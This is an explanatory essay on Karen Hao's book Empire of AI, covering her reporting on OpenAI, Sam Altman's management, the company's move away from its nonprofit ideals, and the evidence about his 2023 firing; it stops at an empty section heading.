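# Karen Hao's portrait of Sam Altman in Empire of AI

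## How did Hao report on OpenAI, and why did the company refuse to cooperate with the book?

*Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI* is a history of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and of its chief executive, Sam Altman. The journalist Karen Hao wrote it without the company's cooperation, and Penguin Press published it on 20 May 2025. Hao studied mechanical engineering at MIT and worked briefly at a technology startup before turning to journalism. She has covered AI for *MIT Technology Review*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Atlantic*. She argues that AI companies resemble colonial empires because they take resources and labour in the name of a universal mission. As part of that argument, she portrays Altman as a gifted persuader whom many of his colleagues came to distrust.

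Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its declared purpose was to benefit everyone by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. According to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a digest of Hao's first article about the company, the founders promised to share research, code and patents, and Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others initially committed $1 billion. OpenAI soon needed far more than that to keep pace with rivals such as Google's DeepMind. In 2019 it created a capped-profit company, a commercial arm in which investors could earn at most 100 times their stake, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors kept control of the whole organization, including the power to fire the chief executive. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

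### The 2020 profile

Hao, then early in her career, arrived at OpenAI's office on 7 August 2019, a few weeks after the Microsoft deal, for a three-day visit. She recalled on stage in London that an editor at *MIT Technology Review* had suggested the profile, and that she was assigned it because OpenAI did not yet seem important enough for the magazine's senior AI reporter (Cadwalladr, 2026, *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*).

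Hao's first meeting was with Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist. She asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this problem when the money could do so much good elsewhere. She remembers Brockman pausing for around 12 seconds. The pause is weak evidence, and Hao was describing it nearly seven years later, but she had meant the question to be easy, and the silence led her to ask harder ones.

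The company also controlled whom she could talk to and what she could see. It warned staff about talking to her and gave her photograph to security. Hao grants that such restrictions are normal for a company, but they struck her as odd in a nonprofit that advertised its openness. She worked around them, eventually conducting nearly three dozen interviews and obtaining leaked internal documents.

*MIT Technology Review* published the article in February 2020. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quotes its central finding, "a misalignment between what the company publicly espouses and how it operates". OpenAI spoke of openness and collaboration while it competed, guarded its work and sought funding. Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, responded on Twitter. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism*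 reported at the time that he called for more transparency and for regulation, and wrote that his confidence in OpenAI's research director, Dario Amodei, on safety was not high.

Altman then wrote to the staff. Hao later obtained the email and describes it in the book. He called the criticism fair: there was a gap between how people saw OpenAI and what it was. To close the gap he proposed changes in the company's messaging. The most serious issue, in his view, was that someone had leaked internal documents. (The email leaked too, which is how anyone outside knows about it.)

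Hao's retelling to Cadwalladr in 2026 has a different emphasis. In that version, Altman tells staff that the article is bad and will hurt fundraising, and that they should keep their heads down, do good work and prove the reporter wrong, since a public fight would only give the article more attention. Hao was paraphrasing from memory in front of an audience, and her version leaves out his concession that the criticism was fair. The book is the better guide to what Altman wrote. It is also somewhat kinder to him, since many chief executives would not tell their employees that a hostile article had a fair point. But Hao had reported that OpenAI's claims did not match its conduct, and she faults Altman for responding by adjusting the claims.

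OpenAI did not speak to Hao again for three years. She was alarmed at first, and wondered whether she had misunderstood the job. Her mentors told her that a reporter who lost access could find other sources, and she learned to cover the company through people willing to talk without its permission. OpenAI eventually resumed some contact, and sent her a comment when she wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* about Kenyan workers who had read and labelled violent and sexual text so that the company could build a content filter.

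### The sources of the book

Hao first planned to write about the AI industry as a whole, extending "AI Colonialism", her 2022 series in *MIT Technology Review* about the people in poorer countries whose labour and data the industry used. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that she settled on OpenAI as the main story because readers needed something concrete to follow through several decades of history. She therefore had to do a great deal of reporting inside the company on who had decided what. This choice is also why the book alternates boardroom scenes with chapters set in Kenya and Chile. Hao says in *An Excerpt from Empire of AI* that her reporting on AI took her to five continents and that she finished writing in January 2025.

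Interviewers and reviewers have given different figures for Hao's sources because some count interviews and others count people. In the author's note, quoted in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*, Hao gives "over 300 interviews with around 260 people". More than 90 of those people were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, and about 40 more worked or had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI. The host of *Downstream*, in a transcript on Coconote, and PPC Land's *Inside the mind of AI’s most powerful CEO* both put the number of interviews with OpenAI people at 150.

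OpenAI insiders were about a third of the people Hao interviewed but accounted for about half of the interviews, so she must have spoken to many of them more than once. Roughly 130 of the 260 people had no job at any of these companies, among them data workers and activists against data centres. Big Think describes all 260 as employed by OpenAI or close to it, which makes the inside reporting sound broader than it was. Ninety insiders is still a large number, given how small OpenAI was for most of the period the book covers, and those who had left could describe the same meetings from different perspectives.

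Documents support the interviews. *The True Threat of OpenAI*, Deck's (2025) review for *The Nation*, mentions company memos and messages from Slack, the chat program that OpenAI's staff used at work. These matter most where memories might have shifted after the board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, a decision it reversed within five days, because the wording of a message from 2020 has not changed since. But the people who pass documents to a reporter choose which ones to pass, so leaked documents are not a complete record.

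Many of the insiders in the book are anonymous. In one passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, Hao attributes a very harsh account of Altman's behaviour to several unnamed senior executives. She probably withholds names because people who talk about a powerful employer risk their careers and sometimes their shares. But readers cannot tell whether a given witness had recently lost an argument with Altman or stood to gain from his fall. Hao knows who the witnesses are and can weigh their motives, so readers have to rely on her judgement until named evidence appears.

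### The refusal

Hao told Mashable that OpenAI first agreed to cooperate with the book, then reversed its position after almost six months of talks and withdrew an invitation to interview staff. She said she had approached the company openly, reminded it of what she had written before, and told it that the book would be critical but that she would give it every opportunity to challenge the criticisms. The interview, now available as Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), discloses that Mashable's parent company was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time. Hao also records the refusal in her author's note. Altman did not speak to her for the book either.

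Hao offers what she calls a theory about why OpenAI withdrew its offer. She held back from contacting employees while she negotiated with the communications team, but as the talks dragged on, she began to wonder whether the offer was sincere or a way to limit how many people she reached. When she was running out of time, she started emailing employees directly, which she thinks frustrated OpenAI. Other authors were also writing books about the company by then, so it could pick the ones it liked.

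This account of the negotiation comes only from Hao, who lost it. The sequence is believable, though, and the theory doesn't require any special malice. A communications department that has other authors to work with has little reason to help one who has promised to be critical and has stopped waiting for its permission. It probably also mattered that in 2020 Altman had treated the leak to Hao as worse than anything she wrote, and now she was writing to his staff.

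Shortly before publication, Altman wrote on X that some books were coming out about OpenAI and about him, and that "we only participated in two", by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. He said no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", but that these two authors were trying to. Mashable took Hao to be the obvious target. So did Hao, who told Big Think that Altman was in effect telling people not to read her book, since there were only three. That goes a little further than his post, which praises two authors and accuses nobody by name. The post does little to explain the refusal, since Altman did not identify anything that Hao had twisted. It did bring the book publicity, because journalists who had not planned to read it now wanted to know what was in it.

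Hao says OpenAI did not respond to the book after it came out, except with a steady stream of favourable announcements that she believes were meant to bury the subject. By her account, nobody at the company accepted her offer to contest the criticisms, either while she was writing or in the months after publication.

### What the lack of access changes

*The Optimist*, Hagey's biography of Altman, came out on the same day as Hao's book. The publisher's page, W. W. Norton's *The Optimist*, says the biography is based on more than two hundred interviews, so the two authors worked on a similar scale. But they had different access to sources, and Altman, his family and his friends all spoke to Hagey. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* calls her book the authorised version, though not a hagiography, and says that being kept at arm's length gave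 Hao's account "more bite".

Hao argues that technology companies give reporters information in exchange for friendly coverage, and that struggling publications find this arrangement hard to refuse. Her argument has some merit, since a company can stop granting interviews and an author halfway through a book has a lot to lose. Her own six months of talks with OpenAI are a fair example, because the prospect of access was enough to keep her from writing to employees. After the company refused to cooperate, she reported more aggressively and came to regard the refusal as a blessing.

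But Hao also told Mashable that OpenAI's refusal to cooperate had disheartened her, because it made it much harder to reflect the company's perspective accurately. She told Hendrix that some of her sources love Altman and some hate him, and she describes him as the greatest asset anyone could have if they share his vision. Admirers can say what they saw in him, but not why he made a particular decision or what he knew when he made it. On those points, *Empire of AI* relies on other people's recollections and whatever Altman put in writing.

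Transformer's review finds that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book, which was written with access to Altman, and often expands on it, including the complaints about Altman's honesty. The two reporters may well have interviewed some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations. But because Hagey also heard from Altman, it is unlikely that Hao's portrait is simply the result of hearing only from disgruntled people.

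The lack of an interview with Altman affects Hao's interpretation of the facts more than the facts themselves. For example, she has the text of the 2020 email, and she takes the plan to change the messaging as a sign that Altman cared more about appearances than about conduct. He might have answered that OpenAI was right to become more secretive and commercial, given what the research cost, and that its real mistake was to keep describing itself as it had in 2015. That reading fits the email about as well as hers does. An interview might have shown which was closer to the truth, or at least let readers hear his explanation.

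## What does the book say about how Altman manages, and about OpenAI's retreat from its nonprofit ideals?

Hao portrays Altman as someone who gets people to agree with him, sometimes before they understand what they have agreed to. She credits him with being very good at raising money and recruiting, largely because he quickly works out what the person in front of him cares about. Most of the complaints about him in the book are that he used the same skill on colleagues, telling opposed groups what each wanted to hear, putting off open conflict between them, and leaving people unsure what he believed himself.

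The skill was useful when Altman was founding OpenAI. In 2015 he emailed Musk to propose an AI lab, describing it in terms that matched Musk's fears about the technology. Musk agreed quickly, and his name helped attract researchers. An unofficial chapter outline of *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki presents this as an early case of Altman mirroring someone he needed. The emails document the proposal, but the mirroring is an interpretation, and any founder looking for a backer would stress common ground. Musk later pressed for more control and suggested folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. Altman then persuaded Brockman, and then Sutskever, that Musk was the wrong person to lead OpenAI.

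Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 was public, so describing it requires no inside source. He asked senators to regulate his industry and steered them towards the dangers of future systems and away from present disputes over copyright and jobs. Even Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype who was in the room, was briefly moved by Altman's sincerity.

### Microsoft, the vision memo and the split

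Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 caused the first serious breach of trust that Hao describes at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and the colleagues who shared his worries about safety were surprised to learn what Altman had promised Microsoft. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), the tenth chapter of the book, Hao writes that Amodei objected to Altman's lack of openness about the deal and to his "apparent compulsion to always tell people what they wanted to hear". People agreed and discovered the misdirection too late. Amodei thought this conduct was immoral and could endanger humanity, though others might have seen an ordinary executive closing a deal.

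The promises understandably mattered to Amodei, because a research director who may one day want to withhold a dangerous model has a harder job if an investor already expects to receive it. But Hao is reporting Amodei's view, and he went on to run a competitor, Anthropic. She points out that Anthropic made use of the contrast, presenting itself as principled and OpenAI as reckless.

Altman wrote in a vision memo in late 2019 that OpenAI had to be first in technical results, computing power, money and "preparation", which covered safety and security. He wanted the company to publish less and to treat internal discussions as if they might become public. He also wanted a yearly demonstration impressive enough to convince policymakers that OpenAI was ahead. OpenAI's leaders cited China, Russia and North Korea as reasons to move fast and keep the strongest models in American hands. Employees began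 to compare their work to the Manhattan Project, and the company introduced countersurveillance audits and distress passwords for its doors.

The memo is better evidence than anyone's recollection of a meeting. It also somewhat weakens the idea that nobody could tell what Altman wanted, since he wrote down his view on whether OpenAI should win.

Altman did not settle how OpenAI's factions should work together. Hao describes three "clans": researchers who wanted to explore what the technology could do, safety researchers who wanted to proceed carefully, and startup people who wanted to ship products. Altman held that OpenAI needed all three, which was reasonable but gave no guidance on who should prevail when they disagreed.

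Two groups at OpenAI disagreed about how soon to release GPT-3, a text-generating model that came out in 2020. A new division led by Mira Murati wanted to sell access to outside developers, and argued that controlled use was the safest way to discover how the model behaved. The safety researchers wanted much more testing first, and became more worried when employees found that GPT-3 could write computer code. OpenAI went ahead because of rumours that Google was about to release a similar model, though Google turned out to be more cautious with its own model, LaMDA. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, the safety group came to believe that Altman staged consultations after he had already made the decisions.

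Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left, and announced Anthropic in 2021. Hao calls the break "The Divorce". In her account, the group left partly on principle and partly because they wanted to control the direction of the technology themselves. She says their new company reproduced much of the scale, secrecy and rivalry they had objected to.

The people who stayed argued about where Altman stood. By then the industry called its two camps "Doomers", who feared that AI could destroy humanity, and "Boomers", who wanted to build it as fast as possible. Altman had seemed sympathetic to both at different times. His more charitable colleagues thought he was somewhere in the middle and had the hard job of representing everyone. Many Doomers eventually decided that he was "a pathological liar, a manipulative abuser, and his own threat to humanity".

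Hao gives a reason to discount that language a little. Much of OpenAI's commercial success came from techniques that began as safety projects, including the use of human ratings to train models. The Doomers felt their work had been stolen and turned against its purpose, and they blamed Altman.

But the complaints are older than this quarrel. Hao reports that senior leaders at Loopt, the location-sharing startup Altman ran in his twenties, twice asked its board to remove him, accusing him of manipulation, but the board kept him. Transformer notes that Hagey found much the same story, including a complaint that Altman sometimes said things that weren't true. Loopt's leaders weren't arguing about AI's risk to humanity, so the Doomers' ideology can't explain these complaints. That makes the Loopt accounts some of the most useful evidence in the book, even though Altman was much younger then.

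### Growth and strain

The dispute over DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, shows what Altman's avoidance of conflict meant in practice. He told safety-minded staff that OpenAI was not investing enough in caution, while encouraging the product teams to keep moving. He could have meant both, since a company can neglect safety and still need to release products. In Hao's account, resolving the dispute fell to Murati, who arranged a compromise in which OpenAI called the launch a low-key research preview. Even a defender of Altman, a partner at Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman ran before OpenAI, told Hagey that he was moral but "conflict avoidant", and that he sometimes moved so quickly that he broke trust.

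Later that year OpenAI's executives heard that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot. They decided to rush out ChatGPT, a chat interface for the older GPT-3.5, instead of waiting for GPT-4. Many employees barely noticed the launch, which the company again described as a research preview. ChatGPT gained a million users within days and 100 million within months.

OpenAI had not prepared for anything like that. Its servers crashed, and it took computing power away from researchers to keep the product running. The staff who dealt with misuse burned out. Managers pleaded for more people, but Altman resisted, fearing bureaucracy, until the company began hiring so fast that its culture changed anyway. One joke was that the decline began with the arrival of colleagues who could make eye contact. Firings became more common, and employees began using a Slack channel meant for anonymous technical questions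 to air grievances.

Blaming Altman for all of this would be unfair, because few companies would have coped well with such growth. The timing of the release is more open to criticism, because the leadership chose it in response to a rumour about a competitor, as it had with GPT-3.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

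Altman responded on X that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He accepted that the provision should never have been in the documents and said he was embarrassed, writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement next to Piper's reporting.

Vox then obtained company documents that made this harder to believe. Gizmodo reported that Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and former head of personnel Diane Yoon had apparently signed some of the provisions allowing OpenAI to take equity back. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had reportedly signed the nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clauses from its exit paperwork and released most former employees from their promises.

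Hao presents the affair as another case of Altman lying. According to Transformer, she handles it better than Hagey, who is sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word.

The signatures prove that Altman could have known about the clauses, but not that he had read them, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers put in front of them. His explanation holds only if he signed without reading and the executives who used these terms on departing staff never mentioned them to him. That is possible, but it would be a serious management failure in its own right. His other defence, that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, doesn't answer the objection, because a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody acts on it.

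Until OpenAI released them, former employees who criticised the company to Hao may have been putting their own money at risk.

### How the ideals eroded

Hao doubts that OpenAI's ideals were ever quite what the public thought they were. The founders privately discussed how talking about openness would win goodwill and help with recruiting, and they recognised very early that they might have to retreat from it. In an extract in *The Atlantic*, quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, she writes that the altruistic OpenAI "is gone, if it ever existed".

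Even so, she describes in detail how the organization changed, with each decision making the next easier to defend. The account starts with the belief that somebody will build AGI soon whatever OpenAI does, so the responsible course is to get there first and share the benefits. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever concluded that progress depended on computing power, and that the amount OpenAI used would have to grow extraordinarily fast. Donations could not pay for that, and the founders' $1 billion pledge turned out to be largely symbolic. So OpenAI created the capped-profit company and went to Microsoft for funding.

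Once OpenAI had taken an investor's money, openness became harder to justify, because published research would help rivals catch up and the investor expected something to sell. By 2021, OpenAI's internal plans fully combined research and business. Products would attract users, whose data would improve the next model.

Altman was not the only source of this reasoning. When GPT-2's results made it seem that larger language models might be the fastest route to AGI, Amodei, who later left OpenAI because he distrusted Altman, argued that the company should race ahead to gain time for safety work. Hao regards that argument as one of OpenAI's main excuses for speed.

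OpenAI's leaders reply that the mission required the money. Brockman told Hao in 2019 that changing the structure served the mission and that the real danger was falling behind. According to Big Think's description of the book's introduction, Altman's side also held that only a for-profit could raise enough to create AGI. A chronology that OpenAI published in answer to Musk supports this. According to it, OpenAI discovered in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. That July, Sutskever wrote that hardware spending would have to rise exponentially every year, but that AGI could probably be built with under $10 billion of hardware.

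This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Altman invented the need for money, because the emails predate his time as chief executive, which began in 2019. But Sutskever's figure also shows the problem with the argument. After ChatGPT, OpenAI and Microsoft were sketching plans for a single supercomputer, Stargate, at around $100 billion. If the mission requires being first, there is no limit to how much money OpenAI might need. Someone who rejects that premise, as Hao does, has no reason to accept the rest. The need for capital also doesn't explain why OpenAI kept advertising its openness after it had begun to give it up.

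### The structure since 2025

OpenAI adopted its present structure after Hao had finished the book. It completed a recapitalization, which reorganized its ownership, on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC. This is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. When the deal closed, the Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

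OpenAI has removed the cap on profits, so the nonprofit no longer has a claim to everything above it. All shareholders now benefit from any rise in value in proportion to their stakes. To partly compensate for this change, the Foundation has a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price has increased more than tenfold after 15 years. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 but loses its exclusive right to supply cloud computing.

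OpenAI retreated less on control than Hao's argument might suggest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, which OpenAI says keeps the mission central. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated at length over the recapitalization plan. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said the state had won concessions on safety and on the proper use of charitable assets.

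But seven of the Foundation's eight directors at the time of the deal, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so any Foundation decision to overrule the company would be made mostly by the company's own directors. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year.

Critics of the restructuring accept that the Foundation's legal power is real. Bracy (2026) and co-author Orson Aguilar explain in their commentary, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, that a special Class N share would let the Foundation sell its entire stake and still control the board. They complain that investors don't know how the Foundation might use that power, since the company's articles give it sole authority over "safety and security decisions" without defining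 them. They also say that California has confirmed it is still investigating OpenAI.

The Foundation has become rich on paper. Its tax filing for 2025 values it at $167 billion and records about $41 million in grants for the year, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The grants were small relative to its assets, though the Foundation began the year with only $14 million on hand and cannot spend its shares until it sells them.

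OpenAI is also moving slowly towards a stock market listing. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported the preliminary filing in June. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying the company wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, 2026). If that was the real reason, it is the kind of decision the nonprofit was supposed to make possible. Money may have played a part too. By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), it had also cut its target for a separate fundraising round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

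### The man or the system?

Hao places OpenAI's history within the larger history of empire. She argues that AI companies take people's data, cheap labour (including the Kenyan workers'), energy, minerals and water, and justify it with the promise of AGI, much as colonial powers justified conquest with the promise of civilization. In the interview *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, she says that OpenAI has grown more powerful than almost any nation state and that "you can only describe it as an empire". Critics dispute the comparison.

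Belief in AI holds together the empire Hao describes. She told Democracy Now!, in *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, that "quasi-religious movements" had developed in Silicon Valley around AI, and she calls her chapter on Altman's rise "Divine Right". Altman turns that belief into investment, staff and political goodwill, so his talent for persuasion matters far outside the company.

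*Empire of AI* calls OpenAI's path the opposite of inevitable, because it depended on these particular founders and financiers, their ideology and their access to capital. Although that seems to put a good deal of responsibility on Altman, Hao declined to make him the main problem when Cadwalladr asked her in May 2026 whether a more upright chief executive would be better. She said she had profiled powerful people partly to show how often rivalry and ego drive their decisions. Their character matters because they have so much power. But she thought that replacing a bad person with a good one would not solve anything, since whoever holds the job makes decisions for billions of people who have no formal way to hold that person to account.

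The two positions are compatible, because particular people can build a system that would then outlast any of them. Hao's evidence supports both positions. Google faced many of the same pressures as OpenAI but was slower to release its language model, so the people in charge did affect the pace. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted Altman, and ended up in the same race. Hao writes that both Doomers and Boomers claimed the moral authority to keep AI in their own side's hands.

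A more candid chief executive would probably have spared OpenAI much of its internal distrust, and might have stopped the threats to former employees' equity. It is much less likely that they would have given up trying to be first, because Amodei, Brockman and Sutskever had all helped make the case for it.

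## How does the book explain the 2023 firing, and does later evidence support it?

According to Hao, OpenAI's directors fired Altman because they could no longer believe what he told them. They had already caught him withholding things when two of his most senior executives came to them with complaints about him. In her account, the board had strong reasons to act but would not tell anyone what they were.

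By the autumn of 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors, who did not work there, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who researched AI policy. Three more directors had left earlier in the year, and nobody had replaced them.

### Hao's account

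By mid-2023, Sutskever doubted that OpenAI could reach AGI, or handle it responsibly, under Altman. Hao's sources told her he thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and harming decisions about safety. In the extract that Slashdot quotes, Sutskever tells the independent directors that he doesn't think Altman is "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Murati, then chief technology officer, separately complained to directors about how Altman managed people.

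The directors had also discovered on their own that Altman had not been open with them about several matters, including a breach of procedure at the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to review models before release. Hao writes that he seemed to lie even while they were confronting him about lying. In a passage quoted by Transformer, she concludes that he was "trying to cloud their visibility" so that the board could never check him.

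On a 15-minute video call, the directors voted one by one to fire Altman. They told him the next day, 17 November. According to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a *New York Times* report carried in the *Star-Advertiser*, he asked how he could help and promised to support an interim chief executive, but changed his mind within hours.

The board told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and it told the staff little more. Murati became interim chief executive and Brockman resigned. Employees feared the company would collapse, and some stood to lose a chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered him and Brockman their own research team. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned.

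Sutskever quickly lost his nerve. He pleaded with the other directors to reconsider, then signed the letter himself. Altman was back by 22 November. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Larry Summers joined it.

### What Hao thought in November 2023

Hao's first reporting had a different emphasis. During the crisis, she and Charlie Warzel published an article in *The Atlantic* based on interviews with ten current and former employees. It described one faction that wanted to sell more products and another that was alarmed by how fast ChatGPT had spread, with the company's leaders split the same way. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) thought the article strongly supported the theory that the firing came from a dispute over commercial speed and safety.

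Hao was more careful. On the day Altman returned, she told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that people outside the board had "absolutely no idea" why it had fired him. She didn't know whether Sutskever had started the process or only delivered the message.

The book explains the firing mainly as a question of Altman's honesty, with the factions at OpenAI as background. The two explanations are compatible, because the directors could do little to stop an unsafe release if they couldn't rely on Altman to tell them what OpenAI was releasing. McCauley made much the same point in a deposition that Elon Musk's lawyers played in May 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. She said the nonprofit structure needed leaders who kept the board informed, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

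### Did senior executives set the firing in motion?

Hagey's *The Optimist* reaches the same conclusion as Hao's book, that the push to fire Altman came from Sutskever and Murati, not from the independent directors as many people had assumed. Both books draw heavily on interviews. Sutskever has since confirmed his part under oath.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the firing (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. After he spoke to the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He thought the board should fire Altman. He sent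 the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he didn't show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

In their April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz describe a dossier of about 70 pages. The larger figure may include the memo on Brockman. Toner's video testimony agrees with Sutskever's about how the process began. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she named Sutskever's approach to her as a starting point but stressed "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single cause.

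Murati's role is less clear. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from her. She has confirmed many of the complaints under oath, but Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she also wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller justification. When Altman texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Hayden Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that Murati's documents mostly make her story more confusing.

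Sutskever plainly wanted Altman gone. Murati supplied much of the evidence, but it is not clear that she wanted the board to use it to fire him, since people can complain about a boss without wanting that.

Murati's role also affects how much weight to give the other accounts. She gave screenshots to Sutskever, who passed them to the directors, and Hao, Hagey and the *New Yorker* reporters all wrote about what the directors had learned. A complaint that appears in a memo, two books and a magazine can therefore come from a single conversation with Murati.

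### Did Altman mislead directors about safety reviews?

Hao bases her account of the breach at the Deployment Safety Board on what the directors discovered, apparently as people close to them recalled it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, gives more detail. It reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.

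Toner made a similar accusation in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She added that he had not told directors beforehand about the release of ChatGPT or about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. Because Toner checked the GPT-4 approvals, Hagey's version of that episode probably depends on her too. McCauley has since testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for the board to do its job. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch article, lists the Indian release among the warning signs that led to the firing.

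Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes Toner's sworn testimony that she first learned of ChatGPT's launch when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Shivon Zilis, then also a director, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis is hardly neutral, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but she and Toner agree on this point.

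The best-known safety allegation at the trial concerned a statement Altman made to Murati, not to the directors. As OpenAI prepared a new model, which the *New Yorker* identifies as GPT-4 Turbo, he told her that the legal department had said the safety board did not need to review it. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and got a different account. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Altman's statement was, as she understood it, untrue.

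Murati knew firsthand what each man told her, so her account is strong evidence that the two men contradicted each other. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because executives sometimes misunderstand lawyers.

Sutskever's memo is not independent evidence on this point. It has a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", but he testified that all of its screenshots came from Murati and that he never spoke to Kwon. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through review or whether Altman had opposed a review. He said he had thought at the time that he knew, and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

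That admission complicates an argument the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made about Hagey's account. In *OpenAI #12*, published in his newsletter thezvi, he wrote that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they were lying about what happened, though he also thought they had botched the firing. But the directors could also have been honest and relied on an honest colleague who hadn't checked his facts. This probably happened with parts of the memo, but it doesn't account for the GPT-4 approvals or the launch of ChatGPT, where the directors had first-hand knowledge.

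### Did Altman misrepresent colleagues to get Toner off the board?

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman was furious. Hao and Hagey both describe his attempt to remove her from the board as one of the events that destroyed the directors' trust in him. He allegedly told another director that McCauley wanted Toner out, when McCauley had never said so.

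In 2024, Toner made the accusation under her own name, saying that Altman "started lying to other board members in order to try and push me off" (Fortune, 2024). The directors were already discussing whether to fire him when this happened. McCauley has since testified about it too, and she is a better witness than Toner on the most important fact, which is what McCauley herself wanted.

Neither woman took part in the conversation, however, and Sutskever's testimony at least partly defends Altman. Sutskever thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper. He and Altman discussed removing Toner, and Sutskever at one point supported the idea, though he couldn't remember the details.

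So Altman did not invent the objection to Toner, and a chief executive may reasonably ask whether a director who publicly praises a competitor should stay. That would not excuse attributing to McCauley something she did not say. The later evidence supports Hao fairly well on this charge, and it comes from named witnesses rather than anonymous ones, but those witnesses are still the people who fired Altman.

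### Did he tell executives conflicting things?

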